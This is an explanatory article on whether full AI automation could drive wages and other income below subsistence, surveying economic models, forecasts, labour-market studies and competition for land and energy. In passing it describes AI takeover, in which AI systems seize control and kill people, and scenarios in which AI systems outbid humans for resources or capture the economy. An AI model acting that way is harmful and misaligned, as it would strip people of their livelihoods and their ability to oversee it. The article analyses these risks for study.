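# Could people die because AI leaves them unable to earn a living?

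## What does death from economic exclusion mean?

Death from economic exclusion occurs when a person dies because they cannot earn, own, receive or produce enough to stay alive, even though nobody attacks or robs them. A landless labourer who finds no work during a famine, and whom nobody helps, dies in this way. The idea has come up again in debates about artificial intelligence because some economists think machines may one day do every kind of work for less than it costs to keep a human worker alive. Most of those economists do not expect people to die as a result. Wages could collapse without causing mass death if people could still live on what they own, receive or produce for themselves.

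### A budget for staying alive

The economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, gave the harm a precise form. In their model a person consumes what her labour earns plus whatever income she has from elsewhere:

c = wℓ + T

Here c is consumption, w is what she would earn by working as much as she possibly can, ℓ is the fraction of that maximum she actually works, and T is all her non-labour income. She needs consumption of at least c₀ to survive. If w + T is less than c₀, she cannot afford that minimum however much she works, and she dies. Korinek and Juelfs call the boundary where w + T equals c₀ the Malthusian frontier, after Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that population growth keeps most people close to it. They say the constraint hardly matters in today's advanced economies, but they include it for the adverse scenarios.

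"Non-labour income" is too broad a category for the present question, since dividends, pensions and home-grown potatoes can fail for quite different reasons. Splitting it up gives a longer condition for survival:

wages + income from property + transfers + self-produced goods ≥ cost of subsistence

Transfers are income that a person gets without working in return, such as a pension, a basic income, foreign aid or charity. Subsistence is the cost of the food, water, shelter and basic care a person needs to stay alive. The left side is close to what Amartya Sen, an economist who studied famines, called a person's entitlement. Any one of the four sources can be enough by itself, so someone dies from exclusion only when all four together add up to less than subsistence.

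To cause death, the shortfall also has to last longer than the person can cover it. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025), an explainer from an online publisher of global statistics, notes that a person with zero consumption would starve, while a person with zero income may be a retiree living quite well on savings. Someone with $1,000 in savings can cover a shortfall of $2 a day for 500 days. Borrowing money or selling possessions can also cover it for a while.

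The same fall in wages can affect people's survival very differently. Suppose that staying alive in a rich country costs $10,000 a year (all figures here are invented) and that wages there drop to nothing. A worker with $250,000 in shares that pay 4% a year receives $10,000 a year and can live on it indefinitely, provided that nobody takes the shares and food prices don't rise. A worker with only $50,000 in the same shares could sell them off gradually, but would run out of money in the sixth year.

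Her colleague owns nothing but has a right to a state pension from the age of 67. If he is 45 when wages collapse, he will need some other transfer to live on for the 22 years before his pension starts. He also depends on the state's ability to pay. Korinek and Juelfs expect that as labour's role in the economy declines, governments will increasingly have to tax other things, such as land. A government that doesn't do so could lose the revenue that funds his pension by the time he needs it.

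The third person is a landless worker in a country without a welfare system. Three of the four sources are already close to zero, so her wage is her whole budget, and if she loses it, only charity or foreign aid can keep her from starving. Her position is common. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, "human capital", meaning their own ability to work. An equally poor neighbour who farms a plot large enough to feed his family meets the condition without a wage.

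### What subsistence costs

The narrowest measure is whether people can afford enough calories. Researchers find the cheapest starchy staple in each country and price the amount that supplies 2,330 kilocalories a day, enough energy for a representative person. As Our World in Data's *Daily cost of a calorie sufficient diet* (2025) explains, this diet is meant to cover day-to-day subsistence, not to provide adequate nutrients. It cost $0.83 a day on average in 2017, against $3.54 for the cheapest healthy diet, according to *Herforth et al., 2022*, an online summary of research for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The researchers counted 381 million people who could not afford even the starchy diet. They treated food as affordable if it took up no more than 52% of a person's income, leaving the rest for other expenses. At the average price, the cut-off was an income of about $1.60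 a day.

A broader and better-known measure is the World Bank's extreme poverty line, which the Bank raised from $2.15 to $3.00 a day in June 2025. The new figure is in international dollars at 2021 prices, a hypothetical currency that adjusts for differences in the cost of living between countries. The Bank based the line on the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries, not on what a person physically needs. Those lines ranged from about $1.50 to $5, and the Bank rounded their median of $3.04. Our World in Data notes that the result is far below the price of a healthy diet, yet the World Bank counts 811 million people, one in ten worldwide, living below it in 2026.

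So $3 a day marks very deep poverty, not the income below which people die. The survival minimum in a poor country must be lower than that, though higher than the price of starch alone. In a cold city where people pay rent, it will be much higher. Any single number is a simplification, because death rates rise gradually as people get poorer.

The line also applies to a person's whole budget, not just their pay. The figures in Our World in Data's *Total population living in extreme poverty by world region* (2026) include benefits and the estimated value of food that subsistence farmers grow for themselves. A forecast that wages will fall below $3 a day therefore covers only part of what the poverty statistics measure.

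### From automation to starvation

Death from economic exclusion might result from transformative AI or full automation. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Full automation is a state in which machines can produce everything people consume for less than the present cost of human labour.

Even full automation would not by itself push anyone below subsistence. Suppose that a machine does a day's work for $20 and that a person needs $3 a day to live. The person can undercut the machine by working for $15 and still have enough to live on. If the machine's price falls to $1, no wage would both win the job and keep the worker alive. Korinek and Juelfs use the term "economic redundancy" only when the machines that replace labour cost less than human subsistence. They point out that automation may make necessities cheaper, so redundancy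 arrives only if wages fall faster than the cost of subsistence.

For automation to lead to mass death by exclusion, four things have to happen:

1. Wages collapse. The most a person can earn from any work falls below the cost of subsistence and stays there.
2. Other income fails. Shares, rents, savings and existing pensions or benefits do not fill the gap.
3. Those with power do not step in. Governments, the owners of the machines and foreign donors could keep people alive with new transfers, and do not.
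4. People cannot feed themselves. They lack the land, water or tools to produce what they can no longer buy.

Unemployment is not on the list because a person with a full-time job can starve if it pays too little, while an unemployed person can live on an adequate benefit. Korinek and Juelfs make the same point in reply to critics who accuse them of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. They are concerned that the jobs would not pay enough to live on, however many new ones are created.

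A chain of this kind is less probable than any of its steps. If each of the four steps had even odds, given the steps before it, the whole sequence would have a one in sixteen chance of occurring. But the steps share a cause, machines cheap enough to make labour redundant, which could make the later steps either less or more likely. Such machines would also produce enormous output, and Korinek and Juelfs conclude that it should "in principle be easy" to share more of it. But the machines could also remove the reasons that powerful people have had for keeping others alive and cooperative. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on what highly capable AI would mean for the Global South, describes this as a transition "from exploitation to exclusion", because colonial rule, though brutal, depended on people's labour, and an automated economy may not. Much of the disagreement about how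 dangerous this route is concerns which effect would be stronger. That could differ between countries, so the chain could run to its end in one and stop at the second step in another.

Three other routes to mass death can superficially resemble death from economic exclusion. Mass killing is the deliberate killing of large numbers of defenceless people outside combat, though scholars disagree about exactly what counts. Expropriation is the taking of people's property by force or by law without fair payment, which can leave the former owners with nothing to live on. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humans and then kill them or use up what they need to survive.

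### Who predicts what

Most economists who worry about AI are concerned with displacement, meaning that people lose their jobs or never get one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey of 69 leading economists that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, they gave a 14% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030, with machines that outperform all humans at many tasks and run businesses as well as competent chief executives do. In that case, the median economist expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, and attributed roughly half of the fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. That would be a large social change, but more than half of adults would still be in the labour force.

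Opinions differ more widely on what would happen to wages if machines could do all valuable work. In the model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), pay eventually converges to the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Labour's share of output shrinks towards zero, yet average wages end up higher than they were before such machines existed. The researcher Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean technology that can replace human workers in every task. He adds, "I am not arguing that humans will starve to death after AGI", because dividends, welfare and charity could support them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, gives his odds more authority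 than he did by presenting them as something that "economic models suggest".

Few people predict mass death from economic exclusion, and the economists who expect wages to collapse mostly mention it as a remote possibility. Barnett returned to the subject in *Life after work* (2025), written with Besiroglu and Erdil, his colleagues at Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They expect most people to become vastly richer. They concede that people who own almost nothing beforehand may "perhaps even starve", but call this risk quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". That qualification leaves out most of the world's population, including nearly all of the 811 million people below the World Bank's poverty line. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a different pessimistic scenario, in which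 the AI itself captures a growing share of the economy and all the gains from faster growth, while the human share gradually vanishes. Even this scenario doesn't amount to a forecast of starvation, because a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy can still be enough to live on.

The broadest public warning so far, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), is about displacement. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released it on 13 July 2026. Korinek organised it with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham. It says that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It names large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity, and it calls for institutions that steer AI towards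 complementing people. It does not discuss wages below subsistence or hunger. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed it, came a little closer to those concerns in a separate comment in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), warning against "leaving most citizens behind".

Within days the list of signatories had grown to nearly 2,000 names, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (Axios, 2026) attributes the breadth of agreement to a text that the organisers had kept "tight and vague". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that the signatories wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied in effect that developers have already chosen a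 direction, since he regards the pursuit of AGI as "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". They disagree about whether governments should intervene early, and neither was discussing survival.

American labour-market studies from 2026 find weaker hiring in some groups but no general loss of work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less-exposed occupations. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the pattern does not prove that AI is the cause. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) likewise attributes higher unemployment in exposed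 occupations to longer job searches, not faster job losses. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, though interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, and an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Goldman Sachs thinks the layoffs are merely delayed, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Pay matters more than these job counts to whether people could starve, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the adjustment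 so far mainly in employment, not base pay. Steady pay is only mildly reassuring if Korinek is right, in his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, that wages will probably benefit from automation up to some threshold and then collapse suddenly.

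## Could full automation push wages below the cost of staying alive?

Full automation could push wages below subsistence, but it could also raise them. Nearly every economic model implies that machines able to produce everything would greatly increase output and greatly reduce the labour share, the fraction of output that goes to wages. A small share of a huge output may still be a good wage. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023; revised version in the *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026), Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending on natural resources, the direction of technical change and returns to scale. Returns to scale describe how output responds when all the inputs that people can increase grow in the same proportion. The two agree on these factors even though Korinek has elsewhere warned of a wage collapse and Trammell has elsewhere declined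 to predict one.

### Why pay depends on the last worker

In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from employing one more worker. Suppose nine bakers make 180 loaves a day and a tenth would bring the total to 195. The bakery gains from hiring her at any wage below 15 loaves a day. If bakers earn only 10, rival bakeries can profitably offer more, and they bid the wage up to near 15. All ten bakers then earn about 15 loaves, even though they make 19.5 each on average, because the bakery would lose only 15 if any one of them left. The remaining loaves go to whoever owns the ovens and the building.

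Employers with little competition can pay workers less than their marginal product, the output that one more worker adds, and strong unions can win more. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, notes that market power changes none of the qualitative results as long as wages stay within some fraction or multiple of the marginal product. Whether people could live on their wages therefore depends on the marginal product of labor in a fully automated economy.

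### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett's January 2025 article for Epoch AI applies this rule to AI that can replace a worker in every task. Deploying such AI on a large scale, he reasons, amounts to adding a vast number of workers. He uses a standard production function:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and artificial together) and K is physical capital such as factories and railways. The marginal product of labour is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Since a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows, unless A or K grows enough to make up for it.

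Capital, K, might not keep up with AI labour in the short run. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American rail network would be a huge job. But Barnett calls this version of the argument imprecise, because AI workers could also build railways and do research, so all three quantities would rise together. If a and b add up to 1, doubling both labour and capital doubles output and leaves the wage unchanged.

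His long-run argument relies instead on inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land. Doubling the world's workers and machines without doubling its land would less than double output, which economists call decreasing returns to scale. In the formula, a and b now add up to less than 1, so wages fall even if capital grows as fast as labour. Economies before the Industrial Revolution worked roughly like this, with population growth holding most people near subsistence. Innovation then outpaced population growth, and Barnett thinks AI-driven innovation could do the same again for many years. He doesn't expect this to last forever, because productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

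In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. Machines that can do any job would remove this limit, since their owners would keep running them as long as the pay covered energy and upkeep. Barnett thinks this could eventually cost far less than feeding a human.

Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence in the first 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. These figures are not outputs of the model, and they allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and an early reluctance to trust AI with management. He is forecasting wages, not starvation, and is broadly optimistic about human welfare. But he adds that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and would then have no adequate wage to fall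 back on.

### A worked example

The following invented economy has 100 workers, a fixed amount of land, and machines that do exactly the same work as a person. Output is the square root of the number of machines and workers combined:

Y = √(M + L)

The wage is the marginal product, 1 ÷ (2√(M + L)), and each machine earns its owner the same amount. Landowners get the rest. A person needs 0.02 units to stay alive.

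| | No machines | 525 machines | 9,900 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| Wage per worker | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| All wages | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Income of machine owners | 0 | 10.5 | 49.5 |
| Income of landowners | 5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Share of output needed to feed everyone | 20% | 8% | 2% |

With 525 machines, workers earn just enough to live on. With 9,900, output is ten times what it was at the start, but the wage is a tenth of what it was, and nobody can survive on it. Feeding all 100 people would take only 2 of the 100 units produced, so whether the workers starve depends on who receives the 99.5 units not paid as wages and what they do with them. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues that if AI brings growth of 5, 10 or 15 percent a year, compensating workers is a modest problem even if it displaces very many of them. Redistribution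 would be very difficult if labour's share fell steeply with only ordinary growth.

The number of machines depends on their upkeep. If upkeep is 0.005 per machine, owners will stop at 9,900, since one more would earn less than it costs. If upkeep is 0.03, they will stop at around 178, and the wage will settle at 0.03, which is enough to live on. In a related result, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that when AI capital is a perfect substitute for labour, adding more of it lowers both the wage and the return on AI capital. Owners therefore have a reason to stop building at some point, but wages may fall below subsistence before they do.

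The square root probably exaggerates the fall, because it gives landowners half of all output. Trammell notes that natural resources currently receive a relatively small share, and he considers decreasing returns a weak force for now. If landowners received 5% instead, the same 9,900 machines would cut the wage by only about 21%. Cutting the wage by 60%, from 0.05 to 0.02, would take about 90 million times as many workers and machines as there were at the start. Better technology could also offset the fall. But the calculation holds the landowners' share constant, and that share could rise if the owners of machines competed with everyone else for farmland and energy.

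### When wages would rise instead

Trammell set out to identify the assumptions under which full automation lowers wages. One concerns returns to scale. The other concerns whether machines and workers are perfect substitutes, meaning that they can replace each other at a fixed rate in every task, or remain slightly complementary, so that more machines make each worker more useful.

A little complementarity makes a big difference. In one of Trammell's examples, which I simplify by leaving out the technology terms,

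Y = (√M + √L)²

This economy has constant returns to scale and could run without workers. Yet adding 9,900 machines raises the pay of its 100 workers from 1 unit each to about 11, even though labour's share of output falls from 100% to 9%.

With constant returns and perfect substitutes, output is A × machines + B × workers, and the wage is B no matter how many machines there are. Trammell points out that we can't work out how large B would be from theory alone. He considers a case in which capital can be either robots or equipment that both robots and humans use. Adding robots is then like adding people to a population that builds enough equipment for its new members, which by itself doesn't change wages. Wages rise if a robot takes a lot of capital to build and fall if it takes very little. For example, if a third of income goes to equipment, an eightfold drop in the capital needed per robot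 halves the wage.

Trammell's table sums up the effect of full automation on wages, provided that there is only one kind of capital and plenty of it:

| | Slightly complementary | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns | Rise or fall | Fall |
| Constant returns | Rise | Rise or fall |
| Increasing returns | Rise | Rise |

Wages reliably fall in only one of the six cases, the one Barnett describes. Trammell argues that under constant returns, a kilowatt-hour of electricity would be expensive because it would produce a lot of valuable goods. So a robot that can do someone's job for the price of a kilowatt-hour doesn't necessarily prevent that person from earning a decent wage, contrary to a common intuition. Cheap robots in a single industry push down pay there because they make the industry's product cheaper, but this doesn't automatically hold for the whole economy.

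Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are similarly hopeful. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns, a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. Their proof does not cover an economy in which land or energy limits growth, the case in which Barnett expects trouble.

If there are different kinds of capital, wages can fall towards zero even with constant returns and some complementarity, and even when land is not scarce. Suppose firms can produce goods either with machines alone or with workers who use tools. As the machine-only method improves, owners move their capital into it and stop investing in tools for workers, so wages fall. In Trammell's formula for this case, if tools and labour contribute equally, doubling the productivity of the machine-only method halves the wage unless workers' productivity doubles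 too. Trammell thinks people with a background in economics are especially likely to overlook this possibility.

Barnett commented under Trammell's post that they had identified almost exactly the same conditions. Trammell replied that he took no position on how likely those conditions are, but that he might be more pessimistic than Barnett because of the movement of capital away from workers.

### The race between automation and investment

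*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models both the path to full automation and its endpoint. It divides human work into small tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and machines take over the simplest tasks first. Each advance raises wages by making the economy more productive, but also lowers them by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. Investment in new capital helps workers by making labour scarce relative to machines.

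Labour keeps its scarcity value as long as the automated fraction of tasks is below K ÷ (K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. If the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of this case, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Once machines can do about 83%, wages plunge by around 85%. Korinek described this kind of sudden collapse in his talk. Rising wages during partial automation would therefore be poor evidence about what comes later.

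They simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise forever. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If they can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, but start growing again around the ninth year, once enough new capital has accumulated to make labour scarce.

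With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage "collapses" from about 1.4 to 0.5, a fall of roughly 64%, and then stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year. Most workers in rich countries could take a cut that large and still earn more than bare subsistence, but someone on $4 a day would end up with about $1.40. No one in the model goes hungry, because a single representative household does all the work and also owns all the capital.

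Trammell disputes Korinek and Suh's calculation of where wages would settle. By his account, they fit a production function to today's economy using two parameters, how easily capital replaces labour and the weight of each input. They then raise the first until substitution is perfect and hold the second fixed. He sees no particular justification for holding it fixed, and says he confirmed this in discussion with Korinek. Other choices would fit today's economy equally well and give arbitrarily different wages. His objection does not refute the idea of a race, but it removes the main reason to trust any specific figure for wages after full automation, including the 64% fall.

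Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input such as minerals to their model, and give it 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years, even in the slow scenario where some tasks always remain for humans. After 25 years, labour no longer earns a premium for being scarce. The wage then drifts down to the minimum return that investors require, which is 0.14 on the same parameters instead of 0.5. Automating research would help wages by speeding up innovation, which raises the returns to every input, including labour.

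### Restrepo's reason for optimism

Restrepo argues that competition ties workers' pay to the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If the computers needed to do a nurse's work could earn $50,000 a year doing something else, hiring the nurse frees them to earn that money, and competition pushes her pay towards $50,000. Computing power is still scarce compared with human brainpower. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers together would match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. He cites an estimate that computing capacity could reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second in the long run, and labour's share of income would then be close to zero.

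To prove that total wages would still exceed their old level, he imagines a small, representative group of workers producing as people did before AGI, in a zone without it. With constant returns to scale, they would produce as much per person as before. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output. But a competitive economy already maximises output, so wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as the old ones.

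Restrepo acknowledges that this logic fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete for them. In the worked example above, the 100 workers could still produce 10 units by farming all the land without machines, but the land now earns 50 units in rent, so they could not afford to rent it. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, the total of wages and income from these resources would still rise. In the example, that total rises from 10 units to 50.5. He reasons that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people collectively, but a landless worker would receive only her wage, which in the example has fallen by nine tenths.

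The proof also applies only to the total wages of all workers, so particular groups could still lose. If computing power is the bottleneck, Restrepo expects a gradual transition in which total wages keep rising. If computers are plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, pay can drop abruptly. Workers with a given skill lose the extra pay its scarcity earned them as soon as machines can do every task that requires it.

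### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

Some commentators answer such worries with the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. Even if one party is better at everything, both gain when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. They conclude that people would always have something useful to do, however capable machines became.

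The principle of comparative advantage is sound, but it doesn't set a lower limit on pay. Suppose a worker can write one report or clean four rooms a day, and a machine can write 1,000 reports or clean 1,000 rooms. The worker gives up a quarter of a report for each room she cleans, while using the machine to clean a room means giving up a whole one. She therefore has a comparative advantage in cleaning, even though the machine can clean 250 times as many rooms. If anyone can rent another machine for $10 a day, cleaning a room by machine costs one cent, so she can earn at most four cents a day. If machines are so scarce that renting one costs $1,000 a day, she can earn $4. Her comparative advantage is the same in both cases, but she could afford to eat only in the second.

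Korinek and Juelfs trace the mistake to applying trade theory to automation. Trade theory takes each country's workforce as given and usually leaves out whether workers earn enough to stay alive. An employer who can choose between people and machines has no reason to pay people enough to live on if machines are cheaper. Defenders of the principle answer that less skilled workers prospered over the past three centuries while population growth and trade brought them into competition with huge numbers of more capable people. But those competitors also had to eat, and employers could not manufacture more of them, as they can machines, whenever wages rose above the cost of a machine.

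Korinek and Juelfs call labour strongly redundant if machines can do every task for less than it costs to keep a worker alive, and weakly redundant if the competitive wage is below subsistence even though some jobs still need a person. They give the example of an economy that needs somebody to switch on the machines each morning. One person can do that job, and everyone else's work is worth too little to live on. Workers could therefore be unable to live on their wages even if some ability proved to be uniquely human.

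Korinek and Juelfs call jobs "nostalgic" if customers want a human to do them simply because he or she is human, and give priests and judges as examples. These jobs could keep wages above subsistence if there are enough of them for the people who need one, and if customers can tell people from machines, still prefer people when machines do the job better, and have enough income to pay for that preference. If a more generous welfare system lets some people stop working, the smaller supply of labour raises wages for those who continue, possibly by enough to end weak redundancy.

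A simple formula gives an estimate of how soon machines could become cheap enough for strong redundancy. If their cost halves every two years, a machine that costs $1 billion per worker replaced would take about 40 years to fall to $1,000. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of steady halving. Trammell's point about the kilowatt-hour also applies, since heavy demand for machines could push up the price of what they run on.

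### Would the process stop itself?

Critics of Barnett object that he treats AI as additional labour, even though firms buy it as they buy looms and trucks, which are capital. More capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era, partly because most machines needed operators and partly because cheaper goods and new industries created other work. AI that needs no operator and can also fill the new jobs would not raise wages in either of these ways. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats AI as a hybrid that performs tasks like a worker but that investors can own and accumulate like capital. In its model, more of this "artificial labour" reduces workers' income if it is a close enough substitute for them and raises it if it is not. Classifying AI as capital therefore doesn't settle what happens to wages.

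Another objection is that if nobody earns a wage, nobody can buy the output, so the process should stall long before wages fall to subsistence. Korinek and Juelfs reply that demand can come from people who live on income from property or benefits, or from investment, with machines producing inputs for other machines. They see no economic law that would prevent data centers from replacing farms.

Edhan and Hellman identify a more plausible limit on automation. Automation needs investment, some of which comes from workers' savings, so a rapid fall in pay could reduce the funding for further automation. This limit disappears at what they call breakaway, the point where savings from capital and artificial labour are enough to fund further automation without workers' savings. Breakaway can happen even if output falls, provided that income shifts strongly enough towards the owners of machines.

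Their results also suggest that average pay could be a misleading warning sign. As machines take over more tasks, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs remain for humans, even while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Statistics on workers' pay would then show no problem while a growing number of people earned nothing.

The critics make a stronger case when they predict that automation will arrive unevenly. Licensing rules, physical work, low tolerance for error and a preference for human company could preserve many jobs for a long time, and Barnett allows for some of these factors in his estimates. The critics also find it absurd to worry about wages in a civilisation that has reached the physical limits of technology, because it could easily meet everyone's needs. It probably could, judging by the 2% in the worked example, but Barnett claims only that people would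 need some income other than wages to share in that wealth.

### How long a fall might last

In some models, wages end up high but take a long time to get there. Berg, Buffie and Zanna, in a 2018 study of robots for the International Monetary Fund, found that real wages fall in the short run and eventually rise, but that this can easily take generations. If pay did fall below subsistence, a recovery after 30 years would come too late for anyone with nothing else to live on.

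Near-term forecasts are much milder. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2026 to 2030, in which AI automates a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI raises GDP growth by less than half a percentage point by 2030, and unemployment is only about a tenth of a percentage point higher. Displaced workers in these scenarios can still move into other occupations, and the prospect of wages below subsistence becomes serious only once machines can do that work too.

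## Could machines outbid people for land, energy and food?

A wage that is enough to live on today may not be enough if food, fuel or housing prices rise. The owners of machines need land, electricity and minerals, just as farmers and tenants do. If their demand grew large enough, it could raise the cost of staying alive even as clothes, phones and software became almost free. Data centres are far too small to have this effect on the world's food supply. By the rough estimate below, they would have to use about 80 times as much electricity as forecasters expect them to use in 2030. Reaching that level would take about three decades at the current rate of growth, or just over six years if their use doubled every year.

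### Why necessities could get dearer in a rich economy

Automation lowers the price of things whose main cost is labor. Land is different because nobody can make more of it, which is also why it lowers wages in some of the models above. A field that could hold either wheat or solar panels goes to whoever offers the higher rent. If the panel owner offers more, the farmer has to match the offer to keep the field, and charge more for the wheat.

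*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this part of a larger argument that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and governments without any AI system seizing power, because machines take over the work these institutions now need people to do. In the milder version, called relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs although the economy around them looks wealthy. The paper describes three economic mechanisms that could bring this about.

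AI systems, or the firms that run them, might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If they also use these resources more productively, markets will keep moving resources away from human uses. In an article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett describes an extreme case in which there are so many AI workers that land anywhere in the solar system is worth more as computer hardware than as farmland, and a person's wage no longer buys enough food. He acknowledges that this may seem very speculative.

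Drivers already compete with hungry people for food in a similar way, and a driver in Ohio can outbid a family in Haiti for the same maize. American law requires fuel companies to blend biofuel into petrol, and most of it is ethanol made from maize. Roberts and Schlenker (2013), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, estimated that the rule diverted to fuel about 5% of the calories in the world's maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. They calculated that this raised the prices of these crops by about 30%, or 20% if farmers fed the by-products to animals.

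Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that if people account for a shrinking share of spending, firms may stop maintaining the supply chains people need and serve more profitable AI customers instead. They expect this to start with rising prices for goods that take a lot of resources to make and end with some necessities effectively unavailable. Entertainment and drugs that produce pleasant states of mind could still be abundant. Farmland might even fall out of use, as it does in a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

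Suppliers are unlikely to neglect people who still have money. If everyone on Earth had $3 a day to spend, they would be a market worth about $9 trillion a year, and somebody would want to sell them food. So neglect is mainly a danger for people who have lost most of their income, or for places too small or remote to support their own suppliers.

The remaining mechanism is the loss of any say in economic decisions. People now steer the economy by choosing what to buy, where to work and when to strike. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and that about 60% of GDP pays for labour. They worry that markets could become too fast for people to take part in and too complex for them to regulate. They compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which live in a system they neither understand nor influence. Having no say wouldn't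 by itself make anyone starve, since the cattle are fed, but it would make the other two problems much harder to correct.

### How much land and power a diet takes

Someone who eats 2,330 kilocalories a day, the amount in the starchy diet described earlier, takes in about 113 watts. That is roughly 250 kilograms of grain a year, which a plot of about 600 square metres can grow at typical world yields of about four tonnes per hectare. Actual diets take much more land, because they include meat, oil and vegetables. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland worldwide, or 1,900 square metres per person, plus about twice as much pasture. In 2011 it estimated that the whole food system, from fertiliser factories to kitchen stoves, used about 95 exajoules of energy a year, or about 430 watts per person.

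The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and expects this to reach roughly 1,000 by 2030. *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (Bolinger and Bolinger, 2022) found that American solar farms produce around 400 megawatt-hours per acre each year, or about one gigawatt-hour per hectare. The table shows these totals per person for a population of 8.3 billion, assuming that solar farms supply all of the data centres' electricity.

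| Per person | Power | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Food eaten, if it is all grain | 113 watts | 600 m² |
| The world's actual food system | about 430 watts | 1,900 m² of cropland |
| Data centres in 2025 | 7 watts | 0.6 m² of solar farm |
| Data centres in 2030 (projected) | 14 watts | 1.2 m² of solar farm |

Solar farms large enough to power every data centre in 2030 would cover about a million hectares, equal to 0.06% of the world's cropland area. The data centres themselves take up much less land than the panels. Generating all of the world's solar power in 2024, a little over 2,100 terawatt-hours according to the think tank Ember, would need an area equal to about 0.13% of cropland if every panel stood on the ground.

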